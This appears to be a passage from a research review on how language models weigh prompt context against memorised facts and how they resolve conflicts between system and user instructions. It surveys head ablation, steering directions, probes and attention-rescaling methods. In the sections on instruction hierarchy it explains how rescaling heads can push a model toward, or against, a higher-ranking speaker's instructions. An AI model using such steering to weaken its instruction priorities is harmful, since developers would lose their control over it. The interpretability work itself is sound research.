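To identify individual heads, the researchers used *path patching*, a stricter form of activation patching. For context heads it has three steps:

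1. Run the model on the ordinary prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a placeholder where the false capital stood, and record the outputs again.
3. Return to the ordinary prompt, hold every other head at its output from step 1, and give the head under test its output from step 2.

If the false capital now becomes less likely relative to the true one, the head was carrying information about the false capital. Holding the other heads fixed isolates this head's direct contribution, but leaves out any effect it has through later heads.

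The resulting method, PH3, sets the output of selected heads to zero. Removing heads that worked against memory raised the share of remembered answers on world capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Removing heads that worked against the context raised the share of the prompt's answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Written instructions were far less reliable. Prompts telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory reduced its remembered answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, though this is a base model, not trained to follow instructions.

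Jin and colleagues identified the heads using questions about capitals, then removed the same heads for questions about languages, countries and continents. They conclude that the heads are universal, but the effect of removing them varied considerably by topic. In GPT-2 XL, remembered answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They also acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that removing them could damage other abilities.

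Li and colleagues later tested PH3 on more subjects. Removing heads identified from questions about capitals also worked for official languages, but not for company headquarters. When the prompt contained no false statement, removing heads to favour memory cut the average accuracy of Google's Gemma, a model with about 2 billion parameters, from 78.1% to 61.2%, while Llama 2 lost only about 2 points.

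### Heads that change sides

The false statements so far were single sentences. Li and colleagues compared them with *coherent conflicts*, in which a whole persuasive passage supports the false answer. Models almost always gave the prompt's answer in these cases.

They took the four heads in Gemma whose removal most helped the prompt's answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. They then removed each head again with the longer passage. The table gives the change in probability, in percentage points, after each removal.

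| Layer, head | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, coherent passage | Remembered answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 | +7 |

With one false sentence, all four heads worked against the prompt's answer, which makes them memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. With the longer passage, two of them strongly supported the prompt's answer. The two prompts could name the same country and false capital and differ only in the amount of supporting text. Li and colleagues call these four heads context heads, but the reversal is the same under either label.

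Four heads in one small model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the effects of the other two did not change direction. But whole layers behaved similarly. Disabling almost any part of the network made the remembered answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a coherent false passage. Across the 26 layers, only six attention parts and one MLP made the remembered answer more likely in all three conditions when disabled.

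The effects of single heads are also not additive. Li and colleagues ranked interventions by how much each one, applied alone, favoured the remembered answer over the one in a coherent passage. The best single intervention raised the remembered answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14.

If each head's contribution to the logits stayed the same when other heads were disabled, adding the contributions would not produce this pattern. But disabling a head in layer 8 changes the input to a head in layer 15, which may change that head's output. Measuring heads one at a time therefore does not reliably predict their combined effect.

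### How one head can do both jobs

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical example of how a head could come to serve both sources. Their model, a transformer with two layers and one head in each, has to do two tasks. In the recall task, the input is a subject such as "China", and the model must produce a fixed answer, "Beijing". In the copying task, a trigger word appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time.

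They show that one arrangement of weights does both tasks perfectly. The first head gives each position information about the word before it. The second head uses that information to find the word that followed the trigger, which it then copies. But the same second head also attends to subjects and turns each into its remembered answer. Its weights contain four adjustable strengths:

- C₁, how strongly it attends to the word after the trigger
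- C₂, how strongly it attends to the subject
- C₃, how strongly it writes the copied word
- C₄, how strongly it writes the remembered answer

Neither task alone causes any trouble. But a prompt can contain both a subject and a repeated trigger, and then the head does both things at once. The model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise gives the copied word. The attention strengths appear as exponentials because the softmax turns attention scores into weights.

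Suppose C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2. The left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies. If a researcher disabled the second head, copying would stop, and the researcher might reasonably label that head a context head. If the researcher disabled the first head instead, the second could no longer find the word after the trigger but could still find the subject, so it would output the remembered answer. It would then be a memory head, even though its weights had not changed. Disabling both heads because both had looked like context heads would destroy the recall that the researcher wanted to strengthen.

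Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a second head, though only in a still simpler model whose first layer already works. Large models may do something different. Still, the example shows that two well-defined abilities don't need separate heads, and that whether a head favours the prompt's answer or the remembered one may depend on the prompt and the state of the other heads.

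### Changing the words instead of the heads

If a model had a memory process and a context process of roughly fixed strength, we would expect the balance between them to be fairly stable. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) looked for such a balance in 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested the false capitals used by Yu and colleagues again and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays.

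Some of the original findings held up. Larger models relied more on memory, though families differed a great deal. The effect of a country's frequency appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. A test of whether each model knew the facts to begin with showed that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the book authors, even without a false statement in the prompt. A model like that will follow the prompt because it has no remembered answer, and its output will look the same as if a memory process had been overridden.

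The wording of the question mattered most. After the same false statement, the researchers either asked "What is the capital of Poland?" or gave the model the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time after the question and 95% of the time after the unfinished sentence. The abstract reports differences of up to 80 points, but the body of the paper reports this 95-point difference and nearly as large ones for several other models.

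Other changes to the prompt had large effects too:

- Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% in favour of the prompt's answer.
- Changing "is" to "is not" in the false statement lowered that share by 42 points in the largest Pythia model but hardly at all in the smallest, so the larger model was doing more than repeating a nearby city.
- A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the statement and the question, raised the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. The same paragraph lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in a Ministral-3 model.

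Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property". Their results support this for the open models they tested, which all received plain text without the formatting that chat models normally expect. The results are weaker evidence against the existence of memory and context heads. Someone who believes in these heads could reply that "Of course" simply makes the memory heads more active. The experiments, which didn't involve intervening on any heads, can't rule that out. But if so, the heads alone can't explain why the model favours one source, and we would also need to explain what determines how active they are on a given prompt.

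Experiments on larger commercial models also find that the setting matters, and that an explicit instruction matters most. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies tested three different situations and therefore disagreed about whether models stick to what they learned. In the first, the model only sees a document that contradicts what it learned. In the second, it gives its own answer before seeing the document. In the third, the prompt includes an instruction about which source to use.

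When the model had not already answered the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the document's false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the model had answered in an earlier turn, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that second condition, well-known facts were harder to displace. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its earlier answer on 84.6% of the obscure items but only 53.8% of the popular ones.

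Instructions produced the largest differences. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer for 6% of the items, Claude for 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 12%, Llama 4 Maverick for 51% and DeepSeek V3 for 71%. These failures are the opposite of those in the Memo Trap, because the models copied from the prompt when the instruction called for what they had learned. This single instruction was enough to make Gemini answer from memory, although it had followed the document 96% of the time even after giving its own answer. That high rate therefore does not necessarily mean that its memory process is weak.

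In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that such instructions work less well when the passage is convincing. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it. With an implausible passage, such as one that blames a dance party for the grooves on a moon of Mars, it scored 71.8%. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its knowledge. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to extract a sentence from the passage. Jeripity Venkata found almost perfect compliance with the instruction to use only the supplied text, but that text was a single short sentence.

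### Heads and the Memo Trap

Li and colleagues applied this work directly to an instruction override by testing three base models on the proverb endings of the Memo Trap.

Li and colleagues designed JuICE to deal with heads that can switch between favouring the prompt's answer and favouring the remembered one. The method first selects a few heads whose effects point in the same direction under several kinds of conflict. It then runs the model twice. The first run is normal and records what those heads output. The second run adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs to the same heads. Because the recordings come from an undisturbed run, changes to early heads cannot distort them.

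| Correct proverb endings (%) | Gemma | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26.5 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Extra instruction in the prompt | 26.6 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Removing heads with PH3 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| JuICE without the recording run | 26.8 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| JuICE | 74.6 | 77.1 | 75.4 |

Further instructions had no effect, but changing a small number of attention heads reversed the outcome on about half of the items. So an override can depend on particular components, and the models could produce the requested ending without retraining. This result is the most direct support for the competing-processes view among these experiments. The one-distribution view is compatible with it but gives no reason to expect it.

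However, the gap between the last two rows counts against dividing the heads into two groups with fixed roles. Without the recording run, the method barely helped Gemma. If each head had a fixed role and contribution, taking the recordings from an undisturbed run should have made little difference. The experiments support a conditional causal claim, that a given head makes a particular word more or less likely on prompts of a certain kind, with the rest of the network in its usual state. "Memory head" and "context head" are reasonable shorthand for that claim, but the labels need testing again whenever the prompt or the rest of the network changes.

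## Does anything inside the model choose between prompt and memory?

Changing a few attention heads can change which answer a model gives, but the same heads promote different answers on different prompts. One possible explanation is a controller, a part of the network that selects whether the answer comes from the prompt or memory. According to the one-distribution view, no such part exists. Several groups have looked for something like it.

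### One direction in layer 16

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) added an explicit instruction to follow or ignore the context, which most earlier experiments lacked. For example, a prompt contains the claim that the capital of France is London, the instruction "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and a question asking for the capital. The two versions differ only in the instruction, so any difference between the model's activations comes from it.

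They scored models by *pair accuracy*. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other. A model that always copied from the prompt would be right half the time, but its pair accuracy would be zero.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task. To find where the instruction takes effect, they used activation patching, copying attention outputs at the last position from one version of the prompt into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Those layers might fetch the answer itself, or they might carry only the instruction, with later layers fetching the answer. The researchers favour the second explanation because the prompt's answer became probable in the network's intermediate states only after layer 24. Patching between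 prompts with the same instruction but different facts also showed that layer 24 matters for both the prompt's answer and the memorised one. They suggest that this layer loads one or the other depending on the instruction.

The paper's appendix attributes much of the remembered answer to attention in layers 13 to 18, which overlap with the layers that carry the instruction, so the two are not completely separate.

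They next looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that would do the same job. Any activation has a coordinate along a given direction, and one can swap that coordinate and leave everything else alone:

new activation = old activation + (other prompt's coordinate − old coordinate) × direction

With the model's weights fixed, an optimiser adjusted the direction to maximise how reliably this swap made the model give the answer called for by the other prompt's instruction.

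Finally, the researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand, to −6 for memory and 6 for context. Pair accuracy in the fine-tuned model was 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruct model, which had never trained on the task. That model scored well below 73% with the written instruction. Steering gave 0% in the base model, but when the prompt included ten worked examples, the steered base model did better than the steered fine-tuned one.

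Since the optimiser chose this direction for its ability to switch answers, its success at switching them is partly built in. Such a direction can even work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The transfer to models that played no part in the training is better evidence, as is a measurement that involved no intervention. For each version of Llama, the researchers measured the distance between the average coordinates under the two instructions. Versions with a larger distance tended to have higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlation was also above 0.87 in Gemma and Mistral models. But these are small sets of closely related models, and a correlation doesn't show that the coordinate causes the better performance.

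### Controller, variable or summary

A direction like this could be a *controller*, a *variable* or a *summary*. In a heating system, the thermostat is a controller because it compares the room's temperature with a target and acts on the difference. The position of its dial is a variable, which the thermostat uses but which does no comparing. A separate thermometer on the wall is a summary, because it shows the temperature accurately but pushing its needle up does not warm the room.

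A controller in a language model would respond to the competing answers and adjust the outcome. A variable would hold a value, such as "use the context", that earlier layers write and later layers read. A summary would record what the prompt says, or which answer is ahead, without affecting the answer. These three interpretations predict different experimental results.

| Reading | Change the value but not the prompt | Change the instruction but hold the value fixed | Make the unwanted answer stronger |
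|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Value responds |
| Variable | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Value need not respond |
| Summary | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Value responds only if it records which answer is ahead |

These are ideal cases. If a variable were only one of several routes from the instruction to the output, changing it would have a partial effect.

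The evidence best fits the view that the direction is a variable. The steering results suggest that it isn't merely a summary, at least at the values Minder and colleagues used. There is also some evidence that it isn't a controller, because the prompt's answer was not yet readable at layer 16, so the direction probably doesn't compare two finished answers.

If that is right, an override could happen either because the instruction fails to set the variable or because later layers don't act on it even when it is set correctly. It is unclear whether this variable has any role in the Memo Trap. Minder and colleagues list its influence on instruction-following in general as a question for future work.

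### Natural values and forced ones

Finding out whether the model uses such a coordinate when nobody is steering it requires a different test. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) ran one in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*. They varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. For example, one prompt states "The grass is definitely purple", while its partner mentions an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. They obtained a direction by subtracting the average activation for weak claims from the average for strong ones, using only prompts whose claims agreed with the model's memory. This procedure does not select a direction for its ability to switch answers.

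Adding four times that average difference to the weak-claim prompts in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. A more informative test swapped the naturally occurring coordinates between matched prompts, at eight layers in turn. This closed 68% of the gap between strong and weak claims in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while using random directions instead had almost no effect.

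Those percentages add the effects of two swaps, one each way, so they would be 200% if each swap closed the whole gap. The average swap therefore closed about 34% of the gap in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The direction contributes to the unedited model's choice, but most of the wording's effect seems to reach the output in other ways.

Adding a second direction in Qwen raised the average effect on the answer from 33% to 69%. This increase is not evidence that the two directions better describe how the model represents authority, because when the researchers rebuilt both from randomly shuffled authority labels, the pair had at least as large an effect in all 99 trials.

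The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from questions about colour closed 9% of the gap, against 57% for one learned from the materials questions. But coordinates taken from the colour questions closed 68% when the researchers inserted them along the materials direction. So the model may use a similar signal for both tasks but represent it in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with a single general-purpose control.

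They also found a direction that seems to summarize how strong a claim is rather than control the answer. They learned it on questions about states and applied it to questions about countries, and vice versa. It distinguished strong claims from weak ones almost perfectly, but intervening on it at any single layer changed the share of answers that followed the prompt by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the wording changed that share by 45 to 49 points. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction, because a signal spread over many layers might also produce this result.

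Two other experiments bear on how much a successful intervention proves. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), where a fact can differ between reality and, for instance, a painting, swapping along a random direction switched Qwen's answer 58% of the time. A direction built from average differences did no better, while a learned direction reached 88% and a learned four-dimensional subspace reached 100%. Success should therefore be measured by the margin over a random direction. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes an "arbitration vector" that works across 27 kinds of fact and calls it a fundamental control signal. A control signal need not be equally strong in both directions, and this vector was scaled by 30 to move the model from copying to recall but by only 3 to move it the other way.

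A single direction may also be too simple a description. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out that the prompt and memory often support or complement each other. On a single axis from memory to prompt, a middle value could mean that both sources contributed a lot or that neither did. They gave each source its own axis and found that two dimensions separated the contributions where one could not. Minder and colleagues may have found a single direction partly because their task required the model to give one of two answers.

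### Neurons and features that shift the balance

Some components influence the balance between prompt and memory but don't look much like controllers. *Entropy neurons* write mostly in directions that the unembedding almost ignores, so they have little direct effect on the ranking of tokens and mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons also hold back copying from the prompt in *Context Copying Modulation*. They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with their averages and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of other neurons.

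The change in the source of the answer was larger than for almost all the random sets of neurons, but still very small. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of those that had matched neither the prompt nor memory, 2.5% became copies, compared with 0.3%. The paper concludes that entropy neurons are responsible for suppressing copying, but that is too strong for effects of this size, and the neurons seem to change the outcome only in a few close cases.

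Zhao and colleagues had earlier steered models with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Their method selects many features that correlate with following the prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that most of these features are unnecessary. They tested questions that the model had answered from memory despite a passage that contradicted its answer. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed the passage on 0.7% of these questions in one dataset. Steering the larger set of features raised this to 69.5%, and steering just eight raised it to 79.3%.

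The smaller set also did less damage on questions where the passage did not conflict with memory. Accuracy on these fell from 100% to 99.2%, compared with 76.8% with the larger set. If the eight features had simply disrupted recall or made the model copy at random, accuracy would probably have fallen further.

The strongest features made later heads attend more to the answer in the passage. This is consistent with later heads reading a variable, and it shows that selecting a source can affect retrieval itself. However, one of the most important patterns developed gradually over layers 26 to 29, so the choice did not happen at a single point. Zhang and colleagues also needed strong steering and could not rule out backup circuits, so the eight features may not be what normally determines the answer.

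Directions with little direct effect on the output can matter more than entropy neurons do. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports an experiment on the 205 of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions that least affect the unembedding's output. Scrambling them in layers 16 to 19 substantially reduced the model's preference for the prompt's answer but left its recall of facts largely intact. Scrambling another set of directions in the same layers damaged both. Logit attribution could easily miss such a signal.

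### A default that known names switch off

In the clearest published case of one group of features inhibiting another, the inhibition affects whether the model answers a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. To trace its computation, they built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku in which interpretable features replace the MLP neurons.

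Features related to sport made naming a sport more likely. Others, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", made an apology more likely, and the model apologised. The paper says that a parallel circuit "outvoted" the sports pathway (the quotation marks are the paper's own). It says the evidence "suggests" that the "can't answer" features are active by default for any question put to the assistant, and the researchers hypothesise that features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the question named Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

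Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

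The circuit can also fail without intervention. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned his name, although it had not learned of a suitable paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

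This is good evidence for opposed processes, one inhibiting the other. It is weaker evidence for a controller, since the "known answer" features respond to how familiar a name is, not to whether the answer is right. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found related directions using sparse autoencoders trained on a base model. The same directions affected whether the chat version declined to answer, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

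### Selection without a chooser

A model can also favour one source over the other without a central component choosing between them. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that handle both text and images a false statement about a famous person, building or artwork, then asked about the same subject by name or with a picture. For buildings, Gemma-3-12B gave the country from memory 2% of the time when the question used the name, and 83% of the time when a picture replaced it.

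In ordinary recall, MLPs at the position of the name retrieve facts about it. When the researchers blocked attention from the name to the false statement, the remembered answer became much more likely. When they repeated the test with the MLP outputs fixed at their values from an unblocked run, most of that increase disappeared. Attention to the false statement had therefore been suppressing the MLPs' retrieval of the fact.

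Blocking the same attention had little effect with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues propose that the model needs more layers to identify a picture, so the suppression comes too late. To test this, they inserted the picture's late-layer activations into the first layer, which gave the model an already identified subject. Remembered answers then fell towards the rate for written names. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap between pictures and written names, but larger Qwen and Ministral models still had one.

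In this account, no component compares the two answers or stores a preference for one source. Reading the statement early enough weakens recall, so the model usually gives the prompt's answer. It can give the remembered answer simply because it identified the picture a few layers too late.

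## What is found inside models when instructions are what conflict?

The results on false capitals may not carry over to instructions. In those experiments, the prompt and the model's memory each supplied a city name, such as "London" or "Warsaw", so researchers could compare two logits. An instruction often specifies how to handle the rest of the prompt instead of supplying an answer, and it can apply to a whole response. For example, if a developer asks for JSON (a data format) and a user asks for plain English, no single token represents either choice.

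A false statement is also evidence, which a model may reasonably weigh against what it learned. An instruction is not evidence in this sense. Wang makes this point about definitions. If a prompt stipulates that "doctor" means "forest" within one document, the word's meaning there is not in doubt. Blending the stipulated meaning with the word's usual associations would be a mistake, though it would be sensible if the stipulation were doubtful evidence.

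Instructions may also take effect at a different stage. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, trained probes on five binary judgement tasks. Changing the instruction left the task information at the input's own tokens largely stable, and that information correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour. They conclude that instructions take effect when the model produces its answer. If they are right, the heads that researchers found by tracing a fact through the prompt could be the wrong ones to examine.

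### A developer's instruction against a user's

Many applications put the developer's instructions in a *system message* before the user's messages, and model makers generally intend the system message to take priority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by writing 41 pairs of incompatible requests and using programs to check the responses. A pair might consist of requests for the past tense and the present tense, or for an answer that opens with "Hello" and one that opens with "Greetings". Each request was tested in both the system message and the user message, so that a model's tendency to write plain English, for example, would not be mistaken for a tendency to follow the system message.

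With only one request in the prompt, all eight models complied more than 94% of the time. With two conflicting requests, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the most compliant model. The researchers also put both requests into a single user message to see what the system message contributed. Compared with this control, Gemma-4-31B followed the system message 45 percentage points more often, and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) points out that splitting the requests between two messages also changes the role attached to one of them, so this control cannot separate the effect of the split from the effect of the role.

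Mentioning a contradiction did not guarantee that a model would resolve it in the developer's favour. Gemma-3-27B's responses mentioned the contradiction 34% of the time, yet moving a request into the system message barely changed how often the model followed it. This may be because Gemma's prompt format has no separate system role.

### Reading the winner from the activations

Llama-3.1-8B performed worst, so the researchers examined its internal activations. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained linear probes to predict which request the response would satisfy. Both outcomes were equally common in the data, so guessing would score 0.50. The best probe scored 0.97. A classifier given only the pair of requests, their wording and which one came from the system message scored 0.80.

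The 17-point gap is the paper's evidence that the activations hold more than a description of the prompt, though it may overstate how much more. The simple classifier weighted each feature separately. It could learn that Llama seldom follows the system message on tense, but not that Llama favours bulleted lists whichever message asks for them, because that depends on two features together. A classifier that also used combinations of features might have scored well above 0.80. The result recurred in two other models, at 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. But the best Qwen probe read the last token the model generated, by which point the response already showed which instruction the model had followed.

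Both views of overrides are consistent with a probe being able to predict the outcome from a model's activations. If a model is about to write JSON in one case and prose in another, its activations have to differ somewhere, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues write that they expected high accuracy for this reason. The probe detects an early form of the output distribution on the one-distribution view, and the state or result of a competition on the competing-processes view.

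According to the paper, arbitration inside the model can be readable "even when it loses at the output layer". That seems wrong, because the probe predicts which request wins, so it isn't reading one that lost. To show that the developer's request stayed active while the user's prevailed, researchers would need to measure the strength of each request separately.

The probes also transferred poorly between categories of request. In Qwen, a probe averaged 0.68 on the category it was trained on but 0.50 on other categories, which is no better than guessing. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. This is evidence against a central arbiter that represents which instruction prevails in the same way for every kind of conflict.

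### Steering towards the system message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change which instruction Llama followed, using four of the 41 conflicts. They counted only coherent responses because, in one setting, 27.6% of the output seemed to comply with the system message even though 98.3% of it was repetitive loops.

| Direction added to Llama's activations | Compliance with the system message |
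|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Direction that best separated the outcomes | 0.156 |

The direction that best separated the outcomes was nearly useless for changing them. A plausible reason is that later layers respond most strongly to some of the dimensions that the method for finding this direction discounts. The method discounts them because they vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which helps a classifier.

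The improvement was uneven too. Steering made Llama give up JSON when the system message specified plain English, with 85% compliance, but could not make it write JSON when the system message specified that. Steering also worked for tense in only one of the two arrangements, though it worked for lists and greetings in both. A direction that represented "follow the system message" should have worked in every case. Some successes were superficial. In one example, the system message specified the present tense and the user specified the past, and the steered model switched to the future. The checker mainly counted past-tense verbs, so it passed the response.

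Still, the rise from 13% to 53% shows that Llama could often satisfy the developer's request without any change to its prompt or weights. This slightly favours the competing-processes view, because it suggests that the request had not simply dropped out of the computation. But the evidence comes from one model and four conflicts about form, and a defender of the one-distribution view can reply that a strong enough intervention will change any network's output.

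*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, gave a less clear result. It compared conflicts between system and user with conflicts inside one user message, where the rival requests came from, for example, a CEO and an intern. Llama followed these social cues much more readily. The probes for social conflicts pointed in similar directions, which were almost unrelated to the direction for system–user conflicts. This difference is only weak evidence of separate signals, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues got nearly unrelated directions from different methods trained on the same data. Zeng's evidence is somewhat stronger than that comparison suggests, because all of the probes came from the same method.

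Zeng then averaged Llama's activations over conflicts between a majority's request and a minority's, and subtracted the average for system–user conflicts. Zeng added this difference to the activations on new system–user prompts, hoping that Llama would follow the system message as readily as it followed a majority. The test prompt asked for the capital of China, with one message asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Steering shortened the answer whichever message had asked for the short one. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following, regardless of who gave the instruction. However, a random direction also shortened the answers in one of the two arrangements, and the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* reports that random directions raised compliance too. The shorter answers might therefore be just an effect of disturbing the activations.

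### Two requests in the same heads

Zeng's logit attributions are more informative. For each prompt, Zeng summed the contributions of each request's words, through all the attention heads, to the logit of the first token the model predicted. In 25.61% of the system–user prompts, the two sums had opposite signs, so one request's words raised that token's logit and the other's lowered it. The share was 16.42% in prompts where a majority backed one request and a minority backed the other.

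This measures opposed influences almost directly, but it can miss some. Suppose the system message specifies English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to write "Je". If the system message adds 1 to the logit of "Je" and 4 to that of "The", the test detects no opposition, because both instructions raised the logit of "Je". But the system message still favored English, because it raised the logit of "The" by 3 more than that of "Je". A quarter of prompts may therefore be an underestimate.

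Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned the measurement into an intervention called V-Steer. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and find the token that it is about to write.
2. For every head, work out how much the words of each request contribute to that token's logit, and select the heads where the user's request contributes more.
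3. In those heads, multiply the information copied from the system's request by 3.5 and the information copied from the user's by 0.25, then let the model write its answer.

In the selected heads, the last step increases the influence of the system's request relative to the user's by a factor of 14. The researchers tried the same rescaling on other sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Heads changed | Responses that follow the system message |
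|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Selected heads | 83.5% |
| All heads | 83.9% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| Only the heads not selected | 5.4% |

Changing the wording had much less effect. Adding a sentence to the system message to say that the model must always follow the constraint raised compliance on a similar set of prompts only from 6.6% to 10.8%, and hardly changed the pattern of contributions across heads. Applying the intervention in reverse, against the higher-ranking speaker in the CEO-and-intern prompts, cut compliance with that speaker's request from 42.1% to 14.9%.

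This is the best causal evidence so far about conflicts between instructions. Information from both requests reaches the output, and shifting the balance between them usually changes which one the model follows. But the evidence supports two competing influences better than two competing mechanisms. V-Steer rescales both requests inside the same heads, so those heads carry both the winning request and the losing one. It also selects heads separately for each prompt, and steering a random half of all heads produces more than half of the effect. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form stable circuits for ranking instructions.

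None of this needs a controller, since a larger attention weight for one request leaves less for the others. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the effect of adding an amount b to an instruction's attention scores. This multiplies the instruction's weight relative to the rest of the prompt by exp(b), so b = 2.64 multiplies it by about 14. In that analysis, it becomes exponentially harder for competing text to override the instruction as b increases.

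### An instruction against a familiar meaning

When a developer and a user disagree, both sides of the conflict are in the prompt. Wang's redefinitions are closer to the Memo Trap, because one side comes from training. In the glossary example described earlier, "forest" is the instructed word and "hospital" the familiar distractor. Wang's interference score compares two margins:

margin = log P(instructed word) − log P(distractor)

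interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with the familiar word

For "doctor" in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin was 8.03, compared with an average of 16.64 for six neutral words. The interference is therefore 8.61, so the familiar word cut the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by a factor of about 5,500, though "forest" remained far more likely.

That example is extreme. The average interference for each of the 11 models ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, equivalent to cutting the odds by a factor of 4 to 15. Arbitrary redefinitions like this one caused the most interference, at 3.97 on average, and antonyms such as "small means big" caused the least, at 1.16. Presenting the definition as the rule of a game produced more interference (3.15) than presenting it as a convention in a technical document (1.75).

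Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the distractor when the prompt contained no redefinition. Except among antonyms, a stronger ordinary preference went with more interference, which is the direction McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian version of the one-distribution view would predict. If a definition simply added a fixed amount of evidence to the model's ordinary preference, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" should add roughly one unit of interference. But the measured increase was between 0.15 and 0.20. So the definition seems to suppress most of the familiar association, which looks more like imperfect instruction-following than weighing evidence.

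Wang's activation patching, described earlier, restored nearly all of the lost margin, but the separate logits show that a patch can lower the distractor without restoring the margin. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the full patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and raised the instructed word's by 0.17, so the margin grew by 3.89. When Wang took the activation for the new meaning from an unrelated item, the distractor's logit fell by 6.02 but the instructed word's fell by 8.04, so the margin shrank by about 2.

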